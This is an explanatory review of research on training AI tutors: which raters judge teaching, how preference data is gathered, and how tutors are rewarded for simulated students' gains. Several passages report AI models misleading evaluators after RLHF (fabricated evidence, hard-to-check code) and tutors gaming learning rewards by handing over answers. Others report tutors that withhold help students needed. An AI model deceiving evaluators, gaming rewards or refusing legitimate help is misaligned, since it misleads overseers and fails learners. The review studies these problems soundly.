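People also differ in the teaching they like. In *Feedback That Clicks* (2025), physics students ranked three kinds of AI feedback on their work. Those who preferred one kind mostly valued explanations of concepts, while those who preferred another valued criticism of their solutions. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), some computer science students found the feedback from one style of tutoring detailed and good for deep understanding, while others found it vague or repetitive.

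Those studies compared individuals, but whole groups may differ too. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (2026), a paper on language learning, states that feedback practices and expectations of teachers vary considerably between cultures, and that researchers need to do much more work on whether AI systems can adapt. A hint may seem evasive to a pupil who expects a teacher to correct every mistake, and pupils who expect to argue with the teacher may find a flat correction rude.

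No published experiment appears to have trained models on different groups' preferences about teaching. Such an experiment could begin with pupils' mistakes, such as turning 3x + 5 = 20 into 3x = 25, and with pairs of replies that differ in only one respect:

- **Directness:** the tutor gives the next step or asks for it.
- **Praise:** the tutor praises the pupil's effort, the result or the pupil's ability. *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2025) reports that specialists consider praise for effort the most desirable.
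- **Correction:** the tutor names the mistake or lets the pupil find it.
- **Deference:** the tutor keeps to a correct answer or gives way when the pupil objects.

Raters from several countries would judge the same pairs. The researchers would first have to check that the raters understood the question the same way, since "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. They would then train copies of several starting models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They should also split each group at random and train a model on each half, to see how much two models differ by chance.

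The tests would have to be large. If one model gave hints 50% of the time and another 55%, a gap about as big as those Ali and colleagues found, researchers would need roughly 1,600 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People from every group should judge the replies, since an AI grader might favour one group's manners. Pupils from every group should also try the next equation alone, because they may not learn most from the style their group likes. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes a way to measure whether training a model on the opinions of one of 13 American groups also makes it more sycophantic. The same check would be useful here, especially for models trained by raters who like a deferential tutor.

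This experiment could also help show whether training passes on a teacher's aim or only a teacher's manner. Suppose raters in one country like blunt correction and raters in another like gentle hints, but both want pupils to understand. If training passed on only the manner, each model would keep to its style whether or not the pupil was making progress. If it also passed on the aim, the models would sound different, but both would try another explanation when a pupil stayed stuck.

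## What difference raters' expertise makes

Raters also differ in what they know. Three kinds of expertise matter for judging a tutor's replies: knowing the subject, knowing how to teach it, and knowing the particular learner. Developers who hire experts as raters mostly look for subject knowledge.

*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) distinguishes content experts, who know the subject, from pedagogical experts, who can adapt their teaching to the learner and the learner's progress. But even a good teacher may not know a particular pupil. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors checked messages that Google's LearnLM had drafted for their students. One tutor recalled that students often got frustrated and lost interest in a question, "so it was a case of overriding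 it". A rater who read one of those drafts a week later could not have known that the student was frustrated or losing interest.

### One mistake and two replies

Suppose a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 writes 3x = 25. One reply shows that subtracting 5 from both sides gives 3x = 15, so x = 5. Another prompts the pupil to check the line by working out what 3x + 5 would be if 3x were 25.

A rater who knows algebra but has never taught it will probably prefer the first reply, because it is correct and complete and replaces the wrong line with the right one. The second reply repeats a false equation, doesn't explain the mistake and leaves the problem unsolved. An experienced teacher may see that a pupil can copy the full correction without learning why adding 5 was wrong. The question in the second reply leads the pupil to 30, which can't equal 20, and gives them a check to use next time.

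*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) lists five criteria for such replies: they should be factually correct, identify the mistake, address the misconception behind it, not give away the final answer, and be clear. Subject knowledge is enough to judge correctness, and both replies are correct. To judge whether a reply addresses the misconception, a rater needs some idea of why pupils add the 5.

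Someone who knows the pupil might reverse the verdict again. A pupil who has already solved ten similar equations has probably just slipped and needs only a quick correction. One who is about to give up may need to see a whole solution. Even an expert rater can't tell these two pupils apart from the line 3x = 25 alone.

### When raters can't check the answer

Raters who can't tell whether a reply is correct have to go by something else, such as its tone. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked the outputs for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

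| Tone | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their counts aren't neutral, but carelessness by the crowdworkers is unlikely to explain the gap. In a related experiment, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a reply to a different request, and the workers marked it down over 97% of the time. However, checking facts takes more effort than noticing that a reply is off topic.

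The same study found that, of ten kinds of error, refusing a reasonable request lowered a reply's overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. This could be a problem for teaching, because a hint withholds the answer the user asked for, and a rater with no teaching experience might treat it as a refusal. Instructions could help, since crowdworkers who first checked for particular errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. Asking raters whether a reply gives away the answer might therefore change which reply they prefer.

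Training on judgements like these can make the problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

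The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One came from people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other from votes in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, much as people in a pilot study had checked programs. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

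| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | Mistaken judgements overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

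Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to follow, but it passed the few tests they wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models misled people far less, so the main problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

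These results are dated, since the models had about 7 billion parameters and current models make far fewer mistakes on such tasks. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare more and less skilled evaluators. Most of those in the reading task described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, but the passages would have taken roughly a quarter of an hour to read, and the evaluators had too little time to make much use of their expertise.

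Later work suggests that experts can notice when training has made a model worse, at least if the training didn't aim at their approval. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz devised an automatic score for five-activity lesson plans that checked each choice against the learner's situation. They took the 30 lowest-scoring of 2,000 plans that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written, and trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to write higher-scoring ones for the same learners. Thirty-one people with education degrees rated the plans before and after, without knowing which had changed.

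The automatic score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the educators' average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same. Each activity was scored separately, so the model had learned to make the same choices in all five, and the educators complained of monotony. The new plans also described the activities in stock phrases, which probably accounts for part of the fall in ratings. Wen's results suggest that the model's faults might have been harder to spot if the researchers had rewarded it for the educators' approval instead.

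### Why teaching is hard to judge

Jurenka and colleagues explained in 2024 why it would be difficult to train Google's tutor on human preferences. Several of a tutor's possible moves may be equally good. For the pupil who wrote 3x = 25, a tutor could suggest testing the line, ask why the pupil added 5, or draw a balance scale. Raters disagree about many kinds of text, but they are likely to disagree more about teaching because there is no settled definition of good teaching. It was also unclear whether learners or educators should rate the tutor, or how to combine their choices if both did.

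Learners are easier to recruit than educators and know what it is like to use the tutor, but they can't always judge its accuracy or its teaching. Jurenka and colleagues regarded educators' judgements of teaching as the most valid. They asked both groups about the tutor they had developed and about a version of Gemini 1.0 instructed to act as a tutor.

Learners spent 45 minutes with one of the two tutors and then answered seven questions. They rated the specialised tutor higher on most of them, but the only statistically significant difference was that they felt more confident about applying what they had learned on their own. Educators then rated the conversations reply by reply and found the specialised tutor significantly better at keeping learners actively involved. They rated it slightly lower for encouragement, but that difference could be due to chance. Learners and educators broadly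 favoured the same tutor, but they answered different questions, and the comparison used only 60 sets of learners' ratings.

The educators often disagreed with each other. The table shows how much they agreed on whether replies did various things, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What educators judged | Specialised tutor | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Explains concepts clearly | 0.66 | 0.66 |
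| Keeps the student participating | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Guides the student to an answer | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Identifies mistakes | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Inspires interest | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Identifies the student's goal or prior knowledge | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Monitors the student's motivation | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| All nine items together | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Raters agreed fairly well on qualities visible in a reply, such as a clear explanation. Their agreement was close to zero on the learner's interest, goals and motivation, which a transcript may not reveal. This may be because teaching experience can't replace knowing the learner. But the measure of agreement can also fall to zero when raters give nearly every reply the same mark, so the figures don't prove this explanation.

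### Teachers, students and crowd workers

Newer studies compare some of these groups, although none seems to have had teachers, students and crowd workers all rate the same replies.

In *PATS*, Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested a tutor that adapts its teaching to a simulated student's personality. They first hired educators through Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, to compare 200 dialogues. Only 42% of these workers passed the attention checks, and agreement was below 0.2. The researchers then recruited four teachers through professional channels to judge 40 pairs in more detail. Both groups preferred the adaptive tutor to two simpler versions, so the more careful recruitment didn't change the result but made it more trustworthy.

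In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), 35 educators compared human tutors with an AI tutor without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI tutor on all four measures, and the preference was significant on all but engagement. Again, however, the educators agreed little with one another.

Such results can still be meaningful. Suppose one tutor is better overall and each rater picks it 60% of the time, whatever the dialogue. Two raters will agree 52% of the time, which is what chance predicts at those rates, so their agreement score is zero. Yet the better tutor will win about 120 of 200 comparisons, and if the tutors were equally good, luck would produce a lead that large less than 1% of the time. This is enough to choose between the tutors, but not to train a reward model, which needs to learn which of two particular replies is better, because these ratings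 contain no information about that.

Raters chosen for their subject knowledge have sometimes agreed with each other more than teachers have. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), three people with bachelor's degrees and a background in mathematics judged tutoring dialogues, for example on whether the tutor gave away the answer. Their agreement was between 0.51 and 0.55. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar had students and professors of language technology compare replies to pupils' mistakes, and the raters' agreement was 0.55. These raters could see the correct solution and whether the pupil had reached it. Their most common reason for rejecting a GPT-5 reply was that it revealed the final answer.

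People without a teaching background can therefore apply a rule about good teaching, at least when someone else has checked the mathematics. But high agreement may only mean that the question was easy. Raters can agree that a reply gives away x = 5 without knowing whether the pupil needed to see it.

Learners and designers can also disagree about such rules. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025) collected ratings of one tutor from six teachers and seven learners. Both groups found it useful, but some learners thought its replies were too generic or too cautious. The designers had made it cautious to encourage reflection. The sample is tiny, but Google's team received a similar complaint, that earlier versions slowed people down with unnecessary questions, and made later versions give answers more readily. A developer who consulted only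 teachers might have learned of such complaints too late.

### Training on teachers' choices

Teachers can also supply preferences while doing their ordinary work. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, tried this in a university probability course. The course ran twice during the study, with 330 students and 15 teaching assistants the first time and 289 students and 13 assistants the second.

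When an assistant graded a piece of work, the system showed two suggestions for written feedback. From the second assignment on, one came from GPT-4o and the other from a small Llama model that the researchers were training. The assistant could choose one, edit one or write new feedback. The researchers treated edited or new feedback as better than both suggestions. After each assignment, they used direct preference optimisation to train the Llama model on the new preferences, about 1,400 pairs on average.

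Ten current and former course staff later compared feedback on student work that the model had not seen in training. They didn't know which model had written which comment. They preferred the trained model's feedback 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%, and considered neither suitable in the other 3%. They also rated the trained model's feedback more insightful, at 3.13 out of 5 against 2.79 for GPT-4o. An earlier version, which had only learned to imitate assistants' past feedback, scored 2.82, so training on preferences seems to have improved the feedback beyond what imitation achieved.

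The assistants knew the subject, had experience with the course and could see each student's work, so they were better equipped to judge than most commercial raters. That makes the result encouraging, but it mainly shows that the model learned what this course's staff liked. In the four assignments without technical problems, assistants still wrote between 49% and 71% of the feedback themselves.

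GPT-4o also graded the feedback using criteria from earlier research. It judged that 32% of the assistants' comments suggested an improvement, compared with 23% of GPT-4o's and 16% of those from the model trained on teachers' choices. The trained model had the most positive tone, at 99% compared with 93% for the assistants. But the ten evaluators often praised the trained model for its useful suggestions, and the criteria were designed for wrong answers, while many of the students' answers were right. This disagreement is a reason to find out what students did with the feedback, which Woodrow and colleagues did not measure.

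### The limits of a teacher's approval

Teachers vary in how they teach, so a model trained on their preferences depends on which teachers the developer asked. In the probability course, one assistant graded all the answers to a given problem, and the model may have learned that person's taste along with the course's standards. Asking more teachers reduces this risk, but majority votes can hide differences between good teaching styles.

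Teachers are also better at recognising bad teaching than at ranking decent teaching. Before Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz trained their model, 90% of the educators' ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, and agreement was close to zero. The educators rated the plans with the highest and lowest automatic scores about equally, although faults in the score may explain that. Agreement rose to 0.27 only after training had made the plans repetitive. Preference training often requires choosing between two decent replies, where a teacher's judgement is likely to add least.

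A teacher who approves a reply because it will help is predicting that the student will learn from it, and that prediction can be wrong. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) asked two people to rate 50 tutor replies for teaching quality and to judge whether the student would then answer correctly. Their ratings of teaching quality had a correlation of only 0.15, and they agreed even less about the student's answer. Two people and ten dialogues are too few to show how well teachers predict learning. But in the UK classroom trial, the advantage of AI-supported tutoring appeared only when students faced a new problem, so someone approving a message as it was sent could not have seen that advantage.

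If teachers prefer the question about 3x = 25 because they have seen such questions help pupils, training on their choices gives some reason to say that the model's habit of asking them has a teaching function, even though the reward did not include any pupil's results. If they prefer it out of habit or fashion, the model acquires only teaching behaviour, although the ratings are the same.

Teachers are still useful as raters. The educators noticed monotony that the automatic score could not detect, and the Harvard physics classes showed that learners' own impressions are a poor substitute. A developer could check teachers' choices against what pupils do next. The developer could randomly give pupils who write 3x = 25 either the question or the full correction, and later have them try 4x + 7 = 31 without help. If both groups did equally well, the teachers' preference for the question would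 not be evidence that asking it teaches better.

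## Training a model expressly to teach

A developer who wants a chatbot to teach can tell it to, give it good lessons to imitate, reward the replies that people or other models prefer, or reward it when a student's results improve. What the model can learn depends on the method. Only the last method directly rewards the student's progress, and in the main experiments that used it, the student was another language model.

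### Telling a chatbot to teach

ChatGPT's study mode, launched in July 2025, responds to a student's question with guiding questions. It runs on what OpenAI calls "custom system instructions", a text the chatbot receives before the conversation begins. Teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy helped write it. The instructions include encouraging students to take part, limiting how much they have to absorb at once and getting them to reflect on their own learning. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked ChatGPT for its instructions in several ways and got the same text each time, which suggests it is genuine.

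At launch, study mode was a prompt, not a newly trained model. OpenAI chose this approach to learn quickly from students' feedback and accepted some inconsistent behaviour in return, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer step by step*. OpenAI planned to train the behaviour into its main models later, according to a guide for students at California State University, Northridge. Anthropic had introduced a similar Socratic mode for Claude in April 2025.

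Students choose whether to use study mode. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* points out that parents can't lock a child into it, so a student who tires of hints about 3x + 5 = 20 can switch it off and ask for the answer.

Prompting was already the most popular way to build AI tutors when Google began work on one. Of 33 papers at a 2023 workshop on generative AI in education, 25 used it. Jurenka and colleagues found that prompting worked for simple adjustments, such as asking which school year a pupil was in and choosing suitable words. But a prompt has to state what a tutor should do, when to do it and any exceptions, and they thought most good teaching was too subtle to write down this way. They likened prompted chatbots to older tutoring programs, which followed rules experts wrote by hand.

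The prompts also had to counteract habits from earlier training. Models tended to give answers away, and learners could persuade them to stop teaching. Models have since become better at following prompts, as Jurenka and colleagues expected, but an instruction can only bring out teaching that a model is already capable of, and the model goes back to its usual behaviour without it.

### Imitation and artificial preferences

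Google therefore trained its 2024 tutor to imitate examples. The team first paid human tutors to teach people by text chat, but these conversations were of limited use because they were uneven and wandered off the subject, with remarks such as "looks like our time is up". Conversations that teachers wrote to demonstrate particular behaviour were more useful, as were dialogues in which a language model played both tutor and learner. The teachers' conversations mostly helped with manner, such as when to pause or encourage, while the artificial dialogues helped with substance, such as finding and correcting mistakes.

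Imitation gives a model replies to copy but no worse replies to avoid. In *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) supplied both without human raters. GPT-4 played a student with biology questions. Two tutors replied, one of them GPT-4 with detailed tutoring instructions and the other a small open model that had learned to imitate GPT-4's tutoring. Each tutor labelled its reply with its judgement of the student's answer, the action it had chosen and the part of the problem they had reached. Whenever the two tutors' labels differed, the researchers counted GPT-4's reply as the preferred one.

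They then trained the small models on these pairs by direct preference optimisation. On new conversations, a Llama model's labels matched GPT-4's 77% of the time, compared with 64% after imitation alone. For a Mistral model, the figure rose from 65% to 74%. Over longer conversations, the Llama model that had only imitated GPT-4 fell from 75% to 60% by the eighth exchange, while the preference-trained versions stayed at about 75%.

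These scores measure agreement with GPT-4, which the researchers assumed was the better tutor. The researchers also used perplexity to measure how readily each model would give a hint or a solution when a hint was appropriate. Perplexity is 1 divided by the average (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to each successive piece of a text, so a higher perplexity means that the model is less likely to write that text.

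| Mistral model | Perplexity of the hint | Perplexity of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.11 | 2.06 |
| After imitation | 2.06 | 5.51 |
| After preference training | 1.86 | 5.49 |

In the table, most of the improvement in this behaviour came from imitation, which made the solution much less likely. Preference training then made the hint somewhat more likely. The Llama model's results were similar. Sonkar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that preference training dramatically improved the behaviour.

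Petukhova and colleagues built their artificial pairs with more control. GPT-5 wrote a reply to each of 5,878 wrong solutions to maths problems. GPT-4.1 then wrote five worse versions of each reply, each meant to fail a different one of the team's criteria for good replies, which produced 29,390 pairs. If a pupil had wrongly written 3x = 25, one worse version might reveal that x = 5, and another might say "Nice try" without mentioning the mistake. Because each pair isolates one fault, a developer can choose how much each fault counts. The researchers halved the weight of the clarity pairs after noticing that many of the "unclear" replies were just paraphrases.

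The training didn't reliably make tutors more accurate. GPT-5 judged 11.7% of a small Qwen model's replies to be free of factual errors before training, 43.1% after imitation and 32.9% after preference training. When the model was told whether the student's solution was right, those shares rose to 56.1% after imitation and 58.3% after preference training. A model that often can't tell whether a student has made a mistake may learn to word corrections well without learning when they are needed.

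A model can learn from artificial pairs of replies any distinction that the makers of the pairs know how to produce, such as the difference between giving a hint and giving the answer. But in both studies, the choice of the better reply did not depend on whether a student learned from it. The models acquired teaching behaviour, and any link between that behaviour and learning came from the judgement of GPT-4, GPT-5 or the people who wrote their instructions.

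### Rewarding a model for following teaching instructions

Google next used human preferences, but without asking raters what good teaching is. Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues (2024) explain in *LearnLM* that schools and companies wanted different, sometimes contradictory things from a tutor, depending on age, subject and culture. The most common request was for a model that would follow a teacher's or developer's instructions even when a student tried to get round them.

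Each training conversation began with its own instruction describing how the tutor should teach. The instructions had to be specific, because the model learned to ignore vague ones that didn't help it predict the reply. Raters judged how closely the replies followed the instructions. Google fitted a reward model to these judgements and used it to train a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, mixing the teaching data with Gemini's general training data. The team found reinforcement learning significantly more effective for this than imitation.

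This design avoids much of the disagreement among educators, because two raters who disagree about the value of hints can still agree that a reply broke an instruction to give only hints. In Coyne's terms, the raters extend the judgement of whoever wrote the instruction.

Modi and colleagues call the people who gave feedback during training only "raters", but they report that the people who evaluated the finished model had advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors. One group of evaluators played learners in 49 scenarios, each talking to LearnLM and to a rival model without knowing which was which. A separate group read the transcripts and judged the teaching. The paper gives two sizes for each group, 186 and 168 for the learners and 248 and 228 for the judges.

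The judges, experts who read the lessons, preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to the Gemini model it was based on by 13%. These figures are average strengths of preference on a seven-point scale, not shares of comparisons won. The experts who had played the learners also preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the Gemini model.

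Researchers also analysed a sample of the reasons the role-players gave for their preferences. Among those who preferred LearnLM, 34% mentioned whether a tutor gave answers away, compared with 19% of those who preferred a rival. But one role-player complained that LearnLM withheld answers even when the student clearly needed them.

Google added some of the same data to Gemini 2.0, so Gemini's ability to teach comes partly from training, whereas study mode relied on a prompt when it launched. This kind of training can make a model stay in a teaching role under pressure, because the developer's instructions take precedence over the student's. That resembles the commitment that an intention to teach requires, but the model is committed to the instruction rather than to teaching. If a developer told it to give every answer immediately, the same training would encourage it to do that. Google also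 wanted Gemini to behave as usual when nobody had asked it to teach, so this training wasn't designed to make it aim to teach in ordinary conversations.

Modi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their experts' ratings translate into learning, and say they want to start measuring learning outcomes.

### Rewarding a student's success

A reward that depends on the student's results would come closer to the definition of a teaching goal. Training takes tens of thousands of lessons, so researchers use a language model to simulate the student.

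Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor called TutorRL this way. The student was a Llama model, and the researchers chose maths problems that it could solve between 1% and 60% of the time. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, the student tried the same problem again several times, with everything the tutor had said still in view. Other models judged whether the tutor had taught properly and avoided giving away the solution. The reward was

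r = s + (q − 1) · λ

Here s is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, q is 1 if every judge accepted the conversation and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty for a rejected conversation. Suppose the student succeeds 90% of the time after being told the answer and 60% of the time after hints. Without a penalty, telling scores 0.9 and hinting scores 0.6. If λ is 0.75 and the judges reject telling but accept hinting, telling scores 0.15 and hinting still scores 0.6.

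| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations with a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, no penalty (λ = 0) | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, told to tutor | 33.1 points | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

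Training the tutor only on the student's success tripled how often it gave away solutions, even though it was prompted not to. It sometimes gave them away in fragments such as "2+3=?". The reward was meant to measure learning, but it also rewarded copying, because a student who can look back at the answer does well on the same problem.

When the researchers based one version of the reward on the judges' verdict alone, without the student's success, handover fell to 3.4%, but the student improved by just 7.6 points. The developer has to choose a balance between the two, and the reward can't determine which is best for learning.

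Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM produced such small gains because it withheld help that students needed. That may be true, but the test also favours any tutor that reveals the answer, so the small gains are weak evidence that people would learn less from LearnLM.

Reinforcement learning did little harm to the tutor's own mathematical ability. On a set of 500 competition problems, the starting model scored 75.4%. It scored 66.0% after imitation training on conversations that the judges had accepted, while one version trained by reinforcement learning scored 73.6%. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one simulated student, covered only mathematics, and gave no delayed test on new problems.

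### Rewarding a good lesson

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used a simulated student but didn't test the student. Instead, a judge model scored each complete lesson for accuracy, withholding the answer, completeness, manageable explanations, Socratic questioning, encouraging reflection, adapting to the student and emotional support. A lesson that ended early received no reward.

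The simulated student was more elaborate than TutorRL's. The simulator tracked which pieces of knowledge the student had mastered during the lesson, and gave each student a profile that included perseverance, attention and the ability to understand and express ideas. Experts who saw one of its replies beside a real pupil's identified which was which 61.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The simulated student showed frustration or disengagement in 2.9% of its turns, while two older simulators never did. Such turns matter because a tutor that trains only with patient students never has to deal with a pupil who demands the answer.

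The judge had learned from 803,000 scores and explanations written by Gemini 3 Pro. Chang and colleagues compared its preferences with those of two experienced teachers on 300 pairs of lessons. Its preferences matched the teachers' on 94% of pairs where one lesson was clearly better, but on only 69% of the close ones.

Training raised the tutor's average score from 69.1 to 84.2 out of 100, as graded by a model that played no part in the training. The score for encouraging reflection rose most, from 37.0 to 82.6, followed by withholding answers, from 41.1 to 76.5. Teachers who didn't know which tutor was which preferred the trained tutor to its starting model about two thirds of the time. But they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which had received this training, to the trained tutor.

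When the reward included no penalty for length, reinforcement learning also stretched the average lesson from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, while the judge's scores rose. A penalty for extra turns, along with other adjustments, brought the average back to 6.9 rounds without lowering the average score. High scores therefore did not require such long lessons, and a real pupil might have given up before the end of one.

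PEARL's judge can reward kinds of teaching that a test would miss, such as encouragement. But it can also reward a lesson that taught the student nothing, just as a teacher reading a transcript can approve one.

### Hiding the tutor's words

Two of TutorRL's researchers returned to its central problem in October 2026. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, named for the problem of how much help to give, changed the test so that a student could no longer succeed by looking up what the tutor had said. Their method, EDUARDO, works as follows:

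1. Before any lesson, the simulated student tries a problem 16 times without help. This is the pre-test, and the tutor never sees the result.
2. The tutor teaches the student using a different problem that has the same structure. The tutor isn't given the solution, and the lesson can last for up to 11 tutor turns.
3. The student tries the pre-test problem another 16 times. It can see its own side of the lesson, but the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor said.

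If the lesson was about 3x + 5 = 20, the test might be 4x + 7 = 31. A hint to subtract 5 would be gone during the test, but the student's own explanation of why it subtracted 5 would remain. Macina and colleagues created 8,671 such pairs by having Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite existing problems with new numbers or a new story. They kept a rewritten problem only if the model reached the same answer when it solved the problem from scratch.

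The student was a Llama model whose parameters stayed fixed throughout. The researchers didn't tell it to act confused, so its mistakes were its own. The score is the normalised gain, a measure from physics education:

g = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre)

Here p_pre and p_post are the shares of correct attempts before and after the lesson. The formula divides the improvement by the largest possible improvement. If the student does worse after the lesson, the score is p_post − p_pre.

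In one pair, the lesson is about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and the test asks for the same sum for 34,034. The student got the test problem right in 3 of 16 attempts before the lesson. Suppose it gets 10 right afterwards. Then p_pre is 0.1875, p_post is 0.625, and

g = (0.625 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875) = 0.4375 / 0.8125 ≈ 0.54

On an easier problem, a rise from 8 correct attempts to 12 would give a score of 0.50. The student would gain four correct answers instead of seven, but in both cases it would cover about half the distance to getting every attempt right. If the student fell from 3 correct attempts to 1, the score would be −0.125.

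The tutor receives this score only if the lesson passes two gates, one for correctness and one for handover. A judge model votes three times on each, and the majority decides. A lesson fails the correctness gate if the tutor says something false, confirms a wrong step, leaves a mistake standing or gets the student to repeat dictated words. It fails the handover gate if the tutor states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves only arithmetic to do. Naming the method in a question also counts, so a tutor who opened with "What do you get if you subtract 5 from both sides?" would fail.

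A lesson that fails either gate receives a reward of −0.2, however much the student gained. The reward for a positive gain also shrinks if the tutor's writing or reasoning is too long. If the visible text in every turn of the example were twice the limit, the reward would fall from 0.54 to 0.27.

### What the gates did and what the test did

Macina and colleagues trained versions of a tutor with 4 billion parameters, leaving out one part each time to find out what it contributed. The last column below shows how a separate model, trained to score teaching, rated the tutor's replies against human teachers' replies at the same points in MathDial, a set of tutoring conversations.

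| Version | Gain on the unseen problem | Lessons with a handover | Replies scored above the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Testing on the lesson's own problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over solutions almost twice as often, yet the student gained almost as much. Telling worked about as well as teaching even though the test used an unseen problem and hid the tutor's words, because the student can restate the tutor's solution in its own turn, which stays visible during the test. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors exploit this by giving the answer and asking the student to repeat it. The researchers conclude that a reward for learning does not by itself separate teaching from telling.

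The tutor learned to withhold solutions mainly because a judge penalised it for handing them over, and in the simulation withholding them did little to improve the student's results. On this evidence, the habit doesn't meet the definition of a teaching function, even if we accept that the simulated student learns. The tutor got a rule about good teaching from the gates, much as it would have from a rater following a guideline.

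The test seemed to affect how the tutor taught. The tutor's replies fared worst against human teachers' replies when it had trained without an unseen problem. But the researchers ran each version only once, at one size, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The 13% in the table is also misleading, because more than a quarter of the tutor's turns in that version reached the student empty and so couldn't reveal anything.

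The gain is a poor way to rank tutors. Most competent tutors scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and two that handed over solutions in at least 83% of lessons still scored 0.13 and 0.14. Much of the improvement apparently came from the student having another try. One of the two tutors that usually handed over solutions was TutorRL, although its researchers had reported far lower rates of handover. Part of the difference probably comes from the stricter definition used in this comparison, which counts naming the method too early as a handover.

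### The habits that training produced

The largest EDUARDO tutor, with 27 billion parameters, had a handover rate of 9% both before and after training. Training changed its teaching in other ways, which Macina and colleagues studied with TutorMoments, a benchmark that uses a simulated student to replay situations from real tutoring sessions. They sorted each tutor's moves into 13 kinds.

| Move | Share before training | Share after training |
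|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify something | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming what the student did | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In one lesson, a student has to compare a sequence that grows by 2 each time with one that doubles. The trained tutor asks what the key difference is, and the student explains it. The untrained model explains the difference itself and tells the student to check the answer.

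The gates can account for the fall in explaining and supplying answers. They don't require a tutor to ask for reasons, so Macina and colleagues regard the increase in asking for them as something that emerged from training. This is plausible, because a student that explains a step leaves itself useful notes for the test. But the tutor's prompt during training also encouraged the habit. It stated that the goal was for the student to be able to solve a similar problem alone, and that students remember best what they put into their own words. The experiment doesn't show whether the habit would have emerged without that prompt.

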